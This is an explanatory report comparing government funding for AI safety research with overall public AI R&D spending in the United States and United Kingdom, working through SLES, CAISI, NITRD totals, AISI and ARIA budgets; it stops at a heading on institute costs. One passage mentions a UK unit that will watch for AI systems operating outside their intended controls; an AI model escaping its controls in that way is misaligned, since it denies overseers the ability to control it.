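# Government research funding for AI safety compared with overall public AI spending

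## What is being compared, and the choices that decide the answer

AI safety research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to find out in advance when they will not. Some researchers look inside trained models to work out how they arrive at their answers, which is called interpretability. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, or look for ways to guarantee that a system stays within set limits. AI companies do much of this work, and governments fund some of it from budgets that also cover other AI research, from medical imaging to farming. Comparing what a government spends on safety research with its total spending on AI gives a rough measure of how much weight it puts on safety.

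The usual economic case for public funding is market failure. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) argue that private firms invest too little in AI as a whole where the risk is high or the benefits take a long time to arrive. Their paper, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, is a working paper of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics. The argument probably fits safety better than most of AI, since a company that pays for a better way of testing models bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. Governments also have a largely non-economic reason to fund safety research, because a ministry that has to judge whether a model threatens national security will want its own staff who can test it.

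Governments fund AI safety research in two ways. They give grants to outside researchers through programmes such as SLES, which supports university research in the US, and Safeguarded AI, which is run by ARIA, a British state funder of high-risk research. They also fund state institutes that spend their budgets on their own staff and computing, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

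### The safety share

The safety share is a fraction:

**safety share = annual public spending on AI safety research ÷ annual public spending on all AI research and development**

Both amounts must come from the same country and the same year. For example, if a hypothetical government announces £60m for AI safety grants over four years and spends £500m a year on all AI research, the grants average £15m a year, so the safety share is 3%. Dividing £60m by £500m gives 12%, four times too high, because it compares four years of grants with one year of total spending.

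That mistake is easy to spot once someone points it out. Deciding what to count as AI safety research funding and what to count as overall public AI spending is harder, and two careful people can use the same public documents and get ratios that differ several-fold.

### Which work counts as safety

A narrow count includes only funding whose stated purpose is AI safety. A broad count also includes funding for related work on AI standards, security, reliability and robustness (whether a system still works when given unusual inputs).

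Anyone can reproduce a narrow count from the programme documents, and it is hard to inflate by relabelling old projects. But it misses safety work funded by general grants, such as a doctoral student's interpretability research on an ordinary machine-learning award. A broad count includes more of this work, but also much routine engineering that funders would have paid for anyway, such as making a camera system work in fog.

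Official categories don't settle which research counts as AI safety. NITRD, the US programme that adds up federal computing research budgets, describes a focus area on the security and resilience of AI systems in its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). It covers research on the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI, which most people would include in a narrow count. It also covers defences against AI-driven cyberattacks and data exposure, which fit only a broad one. The supplement gives amounts by agency and by field of computing but none for this focus area, so its tables don't show how much goes to either kind of work.

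The comparison also depends on whether government AI safety institutes are included. Counting only grants shows how much money outside researchers can apply for, but it understates what the state as a whole is doing, and badly where the institute is larger than the grant programmes. The argument against including institutes is that they also advise ministers and write guidance, and their budgets seldom show how much they spend on each activity.

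If an institute's budget is counted as safety spending, the total has to include it too. Suppose the invented government also runs a £35m institute, paid for outside its £500m research budget. Safety spending is then £50m out of £535m, or about 9%. Leaving the total at £500m gives 10%. The error is small here, but 10% is not a true share, because the £50m includes money that the £500m leaves out.

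### Which figure, for which year

A budget line has three stages. The request, which comes out first, is what the government asks for. The enacted figure is what the legislature grants, and the actual is the amount finally reported for the year. Actuals are the best guide to what researchers received, but they arrive late. In NITRD's tables, "actual" means final budget authority, which is the legal permission to commit money rather than the cash paid out.

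In the United States the stages can lie far apart. For the 2026 fiscal year Congress gave more than the president had requested to all five agencies that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* covers. The request for 2027 looks similar so far. According to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), the administration asked for $854m for NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, against $1,184m enacted for 2026. The House's version came to $1,025m. (All three figures leave out projects that members of Congress earmark.)

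Comparing figures from different budget stages can create a false trend. NITRD reports about $3.9bn in actual federal AI research spending for 2024 and a request of $2.8bn for 2026. A steady $50m of safety spending would be 1.3% of the first figure and 1.8% of the second. Safety would appear to have become a higher priority only because the 2026 request was lower than actual 2024 spending. NITRD notes that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed the request.

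Announcements usually quote the programme total, which covers a programme's whole life. Dividing it by the number of years, as in the £60m example, gives an annual average, but few programmes spend evenly. A new one may pay out very little in its first year while it chooses projects. If the funder publishes yearly payments, those are better than the average. Some funders record a whole multi-year grant in the year they award it, so the average will differ from the official accounts in each year but match them over the full run.

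Charitable foundations sometimes pay part of a government programme, as Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did when SLES opened in 2023. If a foundation covered a third of the invented £60m, the public part would be £10m a year and the safety share would drop from 3% to 2%. The definition covers public spending, so it excludes the foundation's money. Someone who cares more about how much research gets done than about who pays for it could reasonably include that money, since the state's programme may have attracted the gift. Both versions require knowing how much each partner paid, and a joint announcement may give only the combined sum.

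### What the total includes

The safety share depends as much on what counts as public AI spending as on what counts as safety research. For the United States, the largest question is whether to include defence. In NITRD's figures for 2024, the Department of War and its research agency DARPA account for roughly $0.8bn of the $3.9bn total. Leaving them out raises any safety share by about a quarter.

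It also explains the jump in funding between old and new reports. An earlier NITRD series, which the programme describes as "nondefense", put enacted AI research funding for 2024 at about $3.0bn. Subtracting the defence lines from the newer figure leaves $3.1bn, so nearly all of the apparent growth comes from a change of scope.

Defence arguably belongs in the total, because the military pays for real AI research. But Fonteneau and colleagues note that detailed data on AI investment are even scarcer in defence and security than elsewhere, so a total that includes defence may be possible for some countries but not others. Leaving defence out is becoming a more serious omission, as OECD (2026) figures show government research budgets falling in 2024 and 2025 while shifting from energy and the environment towards defence. A civilian-only total will miss that shift.

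Spending on computing infrastructure can also distort the comparison. Government Executive (2026) reports that the US budget request for 2027 contains $1.2bn for AI across the Department of Energy, part of which is for supercomputers. A supercomputer may serve climate scientists as much as AI researchers, and one large purchase can raise total AI spending for a single year, lowering the safety share even if safety work doesn't change.

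Government purchases of AI are the easiest case to classify. The definition excludes them, because a tax office that buys software to sort its letters is not doing research. Published totals often include such purchases, however, or don't make clear whether they do. Fonteneau and colleagues complain that AI investment figures mix money spent with budget allocations, soft commitments and multi-year political plans, and that some cover only research while others include military uses of AI. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories*, a study of how the EU pays for AI, describes the same problem in European headline figures, which combine political targets, private pledges and binding commitments.

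### Two ways of adding up AI research

One way to get a total is to ask the agencies, as NITRD does every year. Its figure has two parts. Core AI is money for programmes mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. Cross-cutting AI is the AI portion of programmes mainly about something else, such as robotics or the management of large datasets. Agency reports can cover laboratories' own staff and military projects as well as grants, and they follow the stages of the budget. But officials decide how much of a mixed programme is AI, and outsiders have little means of checking. In 2024 the cross-cutting part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) figure alone was $980m, a quarter of the national total, so if NIH misjudged that portion, the US safety share is wrong too.

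The other way is to read the grants. Yamashita and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, searched the project databases of 13 funding bodies for words associated with AI. The funding bodies were from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK, the US and the European Commission.

OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes how the team built its list of terms, starting with two existing lists, one from NIH's medical subject headings and one from an earlier research paper. The team used word2vec, a standard language tool, to turn each term into a string of numbers that reflects how writers use it. They then ran the text of AI journals through the same tool and picked out words whose numbers were close to those of the listed terms. After removing words that were too ambiguous, they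 repeated the search on the funders' own project descriptions, which use somewhat different language from journals.

Finally, they divided the list into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", almost certainly refer to AI, so a project counts if its abstract contains one of them. Non-core terms are ambiguous. For example, "neural network" can refer to software or brain tissue. An abstract without a core term therefore needs at least two non-core terms for the project to count. Funders that keep their databases confidential can run the search themselves and share only the results, which makes the method easier to extend to new countries than a survey would be.

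By this count, AI-related funding rose about seventeenfold, from $207m in 2001 to almost $3.6bn in 2019. The increase is somewhat overstated, because some funders had no data for the early years. For the funders with data over a common period, the total rose fourfold, from $525m in 2008 to $2.2bn in 2018. That is about 15% a year, close to the 17% for the full count, so funding grew fast even after allowing for the gaps in the data.

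The count has larger problems as a denominator. It covers only the funders in the sample, which for the United States are just NIH and the National Science Foundation, as the think tank ITIF points out. These two account for only a little over half of federal AI research, by NITRD's figures for 2024. The search also relies on project abstracts, so it misses most of what a state institute spends on its own staff. In other cases the count includes too much. A project that applies existing AI tools to a new problem in medicine counts as AI-related, and since the sorting is yes or no, its whole budget goes into the total.

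The study also does not help measure the numerator, government funding for AI safety. It sorts AI projects into 21 topics under five themes (general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical uses, other uses, and prerequisites and social impact), and safety is not one of the themes. Its data end in 2019, so the figures describe public AI funding before ChatGPT and before any country had an AI safety institute.

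Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more recent count from award records. For the United States in 2024, it finds $5.05bn in AI-related grants, $0.69bn in contracts and $0.12bn in other agreements. The total, nearly $5.9bn, is one and a half times NITRD's for that year, partly because the Index includes purchases. The Index also counts money committed to an award from the point where AI first appears in it, while NITRD tries to count only the AI portion of a mixed programme. For the UK and the rest of Europe, the Index covers contracts but not grants, and many of those contracts list a spending ceiling instead of the amount spent, so its European figures are unsuitable as the denominator for a safety share.

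The OECD has not published a total that repeats the keyword count with later data. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) used the same database, but it applied a machine-learning classifier to sort projects by the UN's development goals.

Its newer estimate of AI spending, from a 2025 paper by Fonteneau and colleagues, uses a quite different method. They multiply a country's total research spending, taken from the national accounts, by an estimate of how much of its research concerns AI. That estimate is the average of the AI share of the country's patents and the AI share of its scientific publications. Across EU members, the patent share averages about 3% and the publication share 14%, so the result depends heavily on the decision to weight them equally.

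The paper puts public and private spending on AI research and development in 2023 at about €90bn for the United States and around €10bn for the UK. The US figure is more than twenty times what NITRD reports for the federal government, so using it as the denominator would make the safety share far too small. The paper gives a separate public figure for the EU, €69bn, but this includes university teachers' pay, computers and software as well as research. Better official numbers are years away. The UN's statistical commission adopted new accounting rules in March 2025 that list AI for the first time, and according to the paper, the first national estimates under them should appear by 2029 or 2030.

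## Working out the share in the United States

Two items in the US federal budget are easy to identify as AI safety research. One is SLES, the grant programme that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the other is CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models. Each has cost roughly $10m a year. The total to divide them by comes from NITRD, and it is less settled than either, because NITRD's figure for 2024 rose by more than $900m between one report and the next. (All years here are US fiscal years, which begin the previous October.)

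### The SLES grants

The programme began in February 2023, when NSF issued a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF planned to award $20m, half from its 2023 budget and half from 2024's, in about nine grants a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5m over four years, but they had to include experiments on a real system.

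A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Applicants had to explain in plain English what it would mean for their system to be safe, list the assumptions this safety required about the system's surroundings, and show how they would check that it was safe, by mathematical proof or rigorous testing. NSF was interested in ways to detect odd behavior after a system's release, and in methods for examining the internals of a trained model to find faults that ordinary testing would miss.

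Under SLES, NSF would not fund projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which probably ruled out work on stopping users from tricking a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. Many people would call that work AI safety. SLES therefore belongs in a narrow count of AI safety funding, but such a count could also include work that SLES did not cover.

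In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects for a total of $10.9m, or just under $1m each. Most concern machines that act in the physical world. For example, a University of Virginia team is creating rare but realistic road scenarios to find out where self-driving software fails, and a Princeton team is developing a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when needed. Only two of the 11 descriptions are mainly about generative AI. A Harvard project studies theoretical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is about enforcing limits on what AI programs generate. If those two grants were of average size, a count limited to general-purpose models would include about $2m, or about a fifth of the round.

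The second deadline was in January 2024. Since the $10.9m covers only the first round, the planned $20m is the better figure for the two years combined. NSF has since archived the call. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI chapter of NSF's 2026 budget request, lists explainability and robustness among more than a dozen research topics, but it names no successor to SLES and divides the money by directorate instead of by topic. NSF probably still funds some safety research through its general AI grants, but its budget doesn't show how much.

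Some of the $20m may not have been public money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to NSF to pass on to research projects through SLES. The call for proposals doesn't make clear whether the $20m includes this grant. If it does, the public part was $15m, or $7.5m a year; otherwise it was the full $20m, or $10m a year.

SLES awards were "standard grants", for which NSF normally commits all the money at the start. A four-year project therefore counts entirely in the year of its award, and the programme's annual total drops to zero after 2024, even though some laboratories could be spending its money until 2028. NITRD's totals also record commitments rather than spending, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

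### CAISI and the rest of NIST

Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11m for 2026 and the administration's request for 2027 at $28m. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, puts the same request at $27m.

The $27m and $28m figures differ in how much they count of the administration's request for $17m more for AI at NIST. Of that $17m, $16.1m expands CAISI and about $0.9m adjusts the cost of existing work. Adding only the $16.1m to the current $11m gives $27m, while the $28m in the NIST slides includes the whole $17m. The lower figure is better for CAISI itself.

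Of the new money, $11m would go towards evaluating the capabilities and weaknesses of American and foreign AI systems and the threats they pose to national security. Gates and Szakal mention cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. The other $5m would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST also expects the expansion to speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. Counting CAISI's entire budget as safety research is therefore generous, but the budget papers don't give enough detail to separate out the safety research.

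According to the House Science Committee, NIST received $56m for all its AI work in 2026, and the administration has requested $73m for 2027. CAISI makes up a fifth of the first figure and would make up more than a third of the second. Most of the rest pays for measurement and standards, which count as safety spending only under a broad definition. The proposed increase is unusual for NIST, since the same request would cut its quantum work by $28m and its biotechnology work by $19m.

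Congress may not grant the administration's request. By June 2026 the House had drafted a budget with $725m for NIST's laboratories, the account that funds CAISI. That is $4m less than the administration wanted and far below the $844m for 2026. The House would give NIST more overall than the administration requested, but the extra money goes to a $175m programme for small manufacturers that the administration wants to close and to $275m of projects earmarked by members of Congress. The laboratory figures don't show how much of the $725m would go to CAISI.

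### The federal total

NITRD's newest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). To get the total, one has to add core AI (programmes mainly about AI) to the AI portion of other programmes:

| Year and budget stage | Core AI | AI in other programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 actual | $2,237m | $1,674m | $3,911m |
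| 2025 estimate | $2,357m | $1,834m | $4,191m |
| 2026 request | $1,834m | $989m | $2,823m |

The second column is easy to miss because the supplement's main budget tables and its chart of the 2026 request show only core AI. Dividing by core AI alone would raise any safety share by about half for 2026 and by about three-quarters for 2024.

The previous edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), put the 2024 total at $2,978m. NITRD labels that older series "nondefense", so the newer figure appears to be higher because it adds military research.

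Defence accounts for only $91m of the $934m gap between the two tables. The older table already includes $715m for defence, made up of $347m for DARPA and $368m for the armed services and other defence offices, while the newer table includes $806m. Without defence, the newer total is $3.1bn, which is close to the older total only by coincidence.

Three civilian agencies account for 70% of the gap. The Energy Department's AI figure rose by $224m, NSF's by $222m and NIH's by $210m. NSF's rise probably reflects extra money, because its entire computing research budget grew by about $249m between the two tables. NIH's computing research budget grew by only $88m, so more than half of its additional AI funding must come from officials counting more existing work as AI. All of NIH's increase is in the mixed programmes.

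A smaller part of the gap comes from supplemental funding, which Congress grants outside the normal budget. The newer totals include it, while the older table lists it separately.

People sometimes quote $3.3bn as US spending on AI research in 2025. That figure also comes from the older table and was the president's request. The later estimate, based on the budgets Congress passed, is $4.2bn, about a quarter more.

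The $2.8bn for 2026 is probably too low as well. The administration asked for $3.9bn for NSF in 2026 and Congress gave it $8.75bn, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). NSF is one of the largest funders of AI research, so actual spending on AI in 2026 could be much closer to the 2025 level than to the request.

### The shares

For SLES, the nearest comparison is with NSF's other AI research. NSF's own figure for 2024 is $636m, from its spending plan for that year:

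$10m ÷ $636m = 1.6%

The share falls to 1.2% using NITRD's count of NSF's AI funding for the same year, $825m. NITRD's count is higher than NSF's for that year but lower for the 2026 request, at $517m compared with $655m. NSF warns that its figures may overlap with other topics, so the same grant could be counted under both AI and manufacturing, for example.

As a share of all federal AI research in 2024, SLES was much smaller:

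$10m ÷ $3,911m = 0.26%

If a quarter of the programme was Open Philanthropy's money, the public share was 0.19%. This calculation also leaves out the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. If the institute cost as much in 2024 as CAISI does now, including it would have raised the narrow count to $21m, or about 0.5%.

CAISI's share for 2026 requires mixing budget stages, because its $11m is the current budget while the only federal total for that year is a request:

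$11m ÷ $2,823m = 0.39%

The request is probably too low, so CAISI's share is probably less than 0.39%. If total spending stays at the 2025 estimate of $4,191m, the share is 0.26%. All of NIST's AI work, at $56m, is 1.3% of the 2025 estimate and 2.0% of the request.

NIST has its own line in NITRD's tables, so its share can also be worked out without mixing stages. In the 2026 request, that line is $54m, or 1.9% of the total.

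A full broad count would be higher than any of these, but the documents don't contain enough to calculate it. The National Science and Technology Council explains changes of more than $10m in agency budgets, some of which are relevant. For 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, requested $30m more for computing to test how well AI systems withstand attack and misuse. Adding that to NIST's $95m in the same request gives 3.8% of the total. At DARPA, several programmes were ending, including Assured Autonomy and one on making AI robust against deception. But the explanations cover only changes, so programmes with steady budgets don't appear in them.

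NITRD's categories don't help much either. The AI portion of its cybersecurity and privacy category, $151m in 2024, is a poor measure of spending on AI security because NITRD puts security problems unique to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals, under core AI. Core AI also includes the interpretability and controllability research that NITRD lists as an aim, and spending on either can't be separated from the category's $2.2bn total.

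### How the share has changed since 2023

Adding the funding for NIST's AI work and SLES gives a broad count that is low but repeatable. The rows for 2023 actual, 2024 enacted and the 2025 request come from the older supplement, and the other rows come from the newer one. The SLES figure is the planned amount.

| Year and budget stage | All federal AI research | NIST's AI work | SLES | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
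| 2023 actual | $3,122m | $35m | $10m | 1.4% |
| 2024 enacted | $2,978m | $52m | $10m | 2.1% |
| 2024 actual | $3,911m | $52m | $10m | 1.6% |
| 2025 request | $3,316m | $95m | none | 2.9% |
| 2025 estimate | $4,191m | $56m | none | 1.3% |
| 2026 request | $2,823m | $54m | none | 1.9% |

The two rows for 2024 have the same safety funding, but the revision changes the share by half a percentage point.

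In the older series, the increase in the share from 2023 to 2024 mostly reflects higher funding, since NIST's AI budget grew by almost half. The share fell in 2025 because SLES had ended and the total had grown, while NIST's budget barely moved. It rises again in 2026, even though NIST's budget falls slightly, only because the administration proposed to spend much less on everything else.

The highest share in the table comes from Joe Biden's last budget request, which was never enacted. It would have raised NIST's AI funding from $52m to $95m. Congress instead funded the government for 2025 through a full-year stopgap law, and NIST ended up with about $56m.

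The 2027 request is the first since then to propose a large increase, and this time nearly all of it is for CAISI. NITRD has no total for 2027 yet, but $27m would be about 1.0% of the total requested for 2026, or 0.6% of the total estimated for 2025. Either would be about two and a half times CAISI's present share.

The outlook is worse for university researchers, who have to compete for NSF's general AI money now that SLES is closed. NSF puts that money at $965m for 2025 and requests $655m for 2027. The 32% cut is smaller than the 55% cut requested for NSF as a whole, so AI's share of the agency's budget would rise. Under this request, NSF expects to fund 7% of research proposals, down from 18% in 2025. Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026 and may do so again.

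Announcements about AI for science can make the total appear to grow faster than it does. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through AI. NSF says its spending will support the mission, but that money is part of the shrinking budget just described. A pledge for AI in science is new money only if it comes on top of what the agencies were already due to receive, so adding the headline sum to NITRD's total could count the same dollars twice.

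Some of the money for such work does appear to be missing from NITRD's total. The House Science Committee notes that a law passed in July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150m to prepare scientific data for AI and the NNSA $115m to use AI in national security work. NITRD estimates all of the NNSA's AI research in 2025 at only $86m, so its total must exclude at least part of the $115m. Adding both sums in full would raise the 2025 total by 6% and slightly lower the safety share, since neither is for safety research.

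NSF's page on AI research is now titled *Super Intelligence* and calls the field "SI", so anyone comparing future budgets with these figures could miss much of the money by searching only for "artificial intelligence".

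## Working out the share in the United Kingdom

The UK government pays for AI safety research mainly through AISI, which tests AI models and studies their risks, and through Safeguarded AI, a grant programme at ARIA. Together they cost about £75m in the 2026/27 financial year (April to March). UKRI, the country's main public research funder, plans to spend £244m on AI in the same year. On these figures the safety share is about 24%, compared with under 1% on a narrow count for the United States. But the £244m leaves out a good deal of AI research, and most of the £75m pays for AISI's own work, so other reasonable ways of counting give a share less than half as large.

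### AISI's budget

In 2023 the government gave £100m to AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. That was a programme total for setting up a new body. The yearly figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry. In April 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated £66m to AISI for 2025/26. In October 2025 it set the budget at £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240m in all, to keep AISI's current operations going. That is a 9% cut, and inflation will reduce the value of the flat £60m each year. The AI Security Institute's website still gives the out-of-date figure of £66m per financial year.

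A year later the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120m for AISI, equal to half of the four-year settlement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period this money covers. If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100m a year.

The £120m was part of a package that *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes as more than £700m for AI safety and British tech firms. Little of the rest is for safety research. A £165m biosecurity scheme will pay for medical countermeasures as well as the use of AI to detect biological threats, and £130m will go to cyber defence. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) also lists £60m for a state fund that invests in AI companies and £18m for a chip design academy.

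The item closest to AISI's work is a new £40m National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to them. Its purpose is AI safety, though it sounds more like incident response than research. Counting the whole £700m as safety research would overstate AISI's part nearly sixfold.

Including AISI's whole budget in a narrow count slightly overstates safety funding. DSIT changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, but its researchers still study whether AI systems behave as intended and how people could keep control of systems that don't. They also test how much models help with cyberattacks. Some of AISI's other work is less directly about the safety of AI systems, such as research on making society more resilient as AI spreads and briefings for ministers and allied governments. However, DSIT lists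 the full £60m as research and development.

AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5bn, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputer programme. If other budgets pay for those machines, the £60m budget understates the cost of AISI's research.

### AISI's grants to outside researchers

AISI runs two grant schemes. One of them, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5m for research on problems such as preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. The UK government capped grants at £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for at least 25 projects.

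The larger scheme, the Alignment Project, supports research on getting advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend. It started in summer 2025 with £15m. By February 2026 it had more than £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and AISI planned a second round for summer 2026.

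To find the public part, one can start by taking away OpenAI's money:

£27m − £5.6m = £21.4m

This is close to an upper limit. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charitable funders also support the project, and the government's announcement doesn't include the amounts they contributed. Some of the public money comes from Australia, whose AI Safety Institute is among the backers. The original £15m is no more reliable as an estimate of British public money, because other companies and foundations had joined before OpenAI and Microsoft did.

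Adding the £21.4m to AISI's budget would probably count some of it twice, because AISI's contribution to the project presumably comes out of its £60m. UKRI and ARIA also back the project, using budgets that may already be in the total. Even if AISI had paid the full £21.4m in a single year, it would have had almost two-thirds of its £60m left for staff, computing and other costs.

### Safeguarded AI

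ARIA's programme has £59m. Its first aim was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, for example, researchers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, then state in the same language what must not happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI must give a proof that its plan stays within those limits, and software checks the proof before anyone uses the plan. ARIA called the AI in this design a gatekeeper.

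The original programme had three parts: tools for writing the models and checking the proofs, machine learning to build AI that could use the tools, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the machine-learning part was to receive £18m, nearly a third of the budget, in a single award to a non-profit organisation. ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for this award.

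In late 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part and focused on the tools. The most advanced AI models were improving so fast that ARIA saw more value in better tools than in specialised AI systems to use them.

ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with guarantees, and so avoid much of the risk of a general-purpose chat service. This depended on the most dangerous models not being openly released, and ARIA concluded that they would be. It then cancelled a planned second round of applications, let the existing projects finish, and in May 2026 published a new plan centred on cybersecurity.

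Eight projects now share £22m to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to methods of containing AI agents. ARIA is taking further proposals. The selected teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build.

Most of this new work doesn't belong in a narrow count. A proof that Android's code has no security holes protects phones from attackers, but it would be just as useful if people had written all the code. Work on containing AI agents is clearly safety research, but ARIA gives only a combined sum for the eight projects.

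The case for keeping the tools is stronger. ARIA argues that AI agents already write software much faster than people can check it, so anyone who wants to rely on their output needs a faster way to verify it. The tools also continue the original plan to put guarantees on what an AI system produces. Moving only the £22m to the broad count leaves £37m of the £59m in the narrow one.

If the programme lasts four years, £59m is about £15m a year and £37m is about £9m a year. If it lasts five years, £59m is about £12m a year. Either way, the programme is a small part of ARIA's £220m budget for 2026/27.

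ARIA has a separate programme of about £50m, Scaling Trust, on how AI agents can deal with one another securely. It is partly about AI safety and partly about making agents useful for business, so it fits best in a broad count. Spread over four years, it would add about £12m a year.

### What goes into the total

The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts UKRI's AI funding at a record £1.6bn over the four years to 2030, an average of £400m a year. UKRI plans to spend much less than that at first. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £143m for AI under government priorities and £101m under support for innovative companies in 2026/27, a total of £244m. The total rises to £524m by 2029/30.

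These sums cover only funding aimed directly at AI. UKRI says it has significant further AI spending in the rest of its budget, but it doesn't publish an amount alongside the £1.6bn. For example, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council has £292m in 2026/27 for projects that researchers propose themselves, some of which will be about AI. Like the "core AI" column in the American figures, the £244m therefore excludes the AI portion of other programmes.

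The numerator, funding for safety research, has the same gap. Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy, which also mentions explainable AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions. UKRI probably funds safety research in these areas, but the strategy announcement gives no figure for it.

Defence is mostly missing too. UKRI plans to spend £147m on defence and national security in 2026/27 but doesn't say how much of that is for AI, and the Ministry of Defence funds research from its own budget. In the United States, defence makes up about a fifth of federal AI research. If the proportion were the same in Britain, including defence would lower the share from 24% to 19%.

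Including computing makes a larger difference to the share. UKRI has set aside £750m for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh, of which £240m falls in 2026/27. That is almost as much as all its targeted AI money for the year, which UKRI lists separately. Only part of the £240m is for AI research, but leaving out the whole amount ignores a resource that AI researchers will use.

UKRI's strategy will also help deliver up to £250m of cloud computing for the AI Research Resource and a £36m upgrade to a Cambridge supercomputer. It isn't clear whether the £1.6bn includes this money, so adding it could count it twice.

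### The shares

The basic calculation for 2026/27 uses AISI's £60m and the whole of Safeguarded AI. Both also have to go into the total, since neither is part of UKRI's budget:

(£60m + £15m) ÷ (£244m + £60m + £15m) = £75m ÷ £319m = 24%

The other rows below each change one thing.

| Way of counting, 2026/27 | Safety spending | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | £75m | £319m | 24% |
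| Without Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity projects as safety | £69m | £319m | 22% |
| Without any of Safeguarded AI as safety | £60m | £319m | 19% |
| UKRI's four-year average in the total | £75m | £471m | 16% |
| Edinburgh supercomputer in the total | £75m | £559m | 13% |
| Only grants as safety | £26m | £319m | 8% |

The argument over Safeguarded AI has little effect on the share, because AISI is four times its size. Leaving out AISI's own research changes the share most. The £26m in the last row is £15m from ARIA plus about £11m from the Alignment Project, assuming the project's £21.4m covers two years. Some of that £21.4m is private or foreign money, so the real figure is probably lower. Counting only grants and adding the supercomputer to the total lowers the share to about 5%.

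The 24% is probably too high, because UKRI's £244m likely leaves out more general AI research than safety research. If the AI work elsewhere in UKRI's budget were as large as the targeted part and contained no safety research, the share would be 13%. As a rough check, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that DSIT received £2bn in 2025 to carry out the government's AI action plan, and AISI's £240m is 12% of that. However, the £2bn also pays for computing and includes up to £500m for a unit that works with AI companies, so it isn't a research total.

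### How the share has changed since 2023

Public spending on AI safety probably rose until 2025/26, then slipped when AISI's budget fell from £66m to £60m. If the taskforce and AISI spent the £100m of 2023 evenly over two financial years, they had £50m a year, and the £66m for 2025/26 was an increase of about a third. Comparing the later budgets with the full £100m can make it look as if the government cut AISI's funding by a third or more. Safeguarded AI, whose first grant calls came in 2024, added roughly £15m a year.

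Any change in the share is harder to measure. UKRI changed how it divides its budget for 2026/27 and warns against direct comparison with earlier years, so these tables don't include a comparable figure for 2023.

The share is easier to work out for future years. The table below leaves out ARIA because its Safeguarded AI programme may end before 2030. The total is AISI's budget plus UKRI's AI funding. The last two columns assume that AISI spends its extra £120m evenly over three years.

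| Financial year | UKRI's AI money | AISI before the 2026 Budget | Share | AISI with the extra £120m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £244m | £60m | 20% | £60m | 20% |
| 2027/28 | £363m | £60m | 14% | £100m | 22% |
| 2028/29 | £455m | £60m | 12% | £100m | 18% |
| 2029/30 | £524m | £60m | 10% | £100m | 16% |

Under the earlier plan, AISI's share would have halved without a further cut to its budget, because UKRI's AI money more than doubles. The extra £120m delays the decline by about a year. To keep its 20% share in 2029/30, AISI would need about £129m that year. DSIT and UKRI treat their figures as a guide and may move money between years, so the later rows are less certain than the first.

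## Comparing countries and judging whether the share is too small

Several governments have announced how much their AI safety institutes will receive, but calculating the share spent on safety also requires a matching total for public AI research. The international totals described earlier either end in 2019 or include private spending. For most countries, the comparison therefore has to use institute budgets, with counts of research papers as a second measure.

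### What the institutes cost

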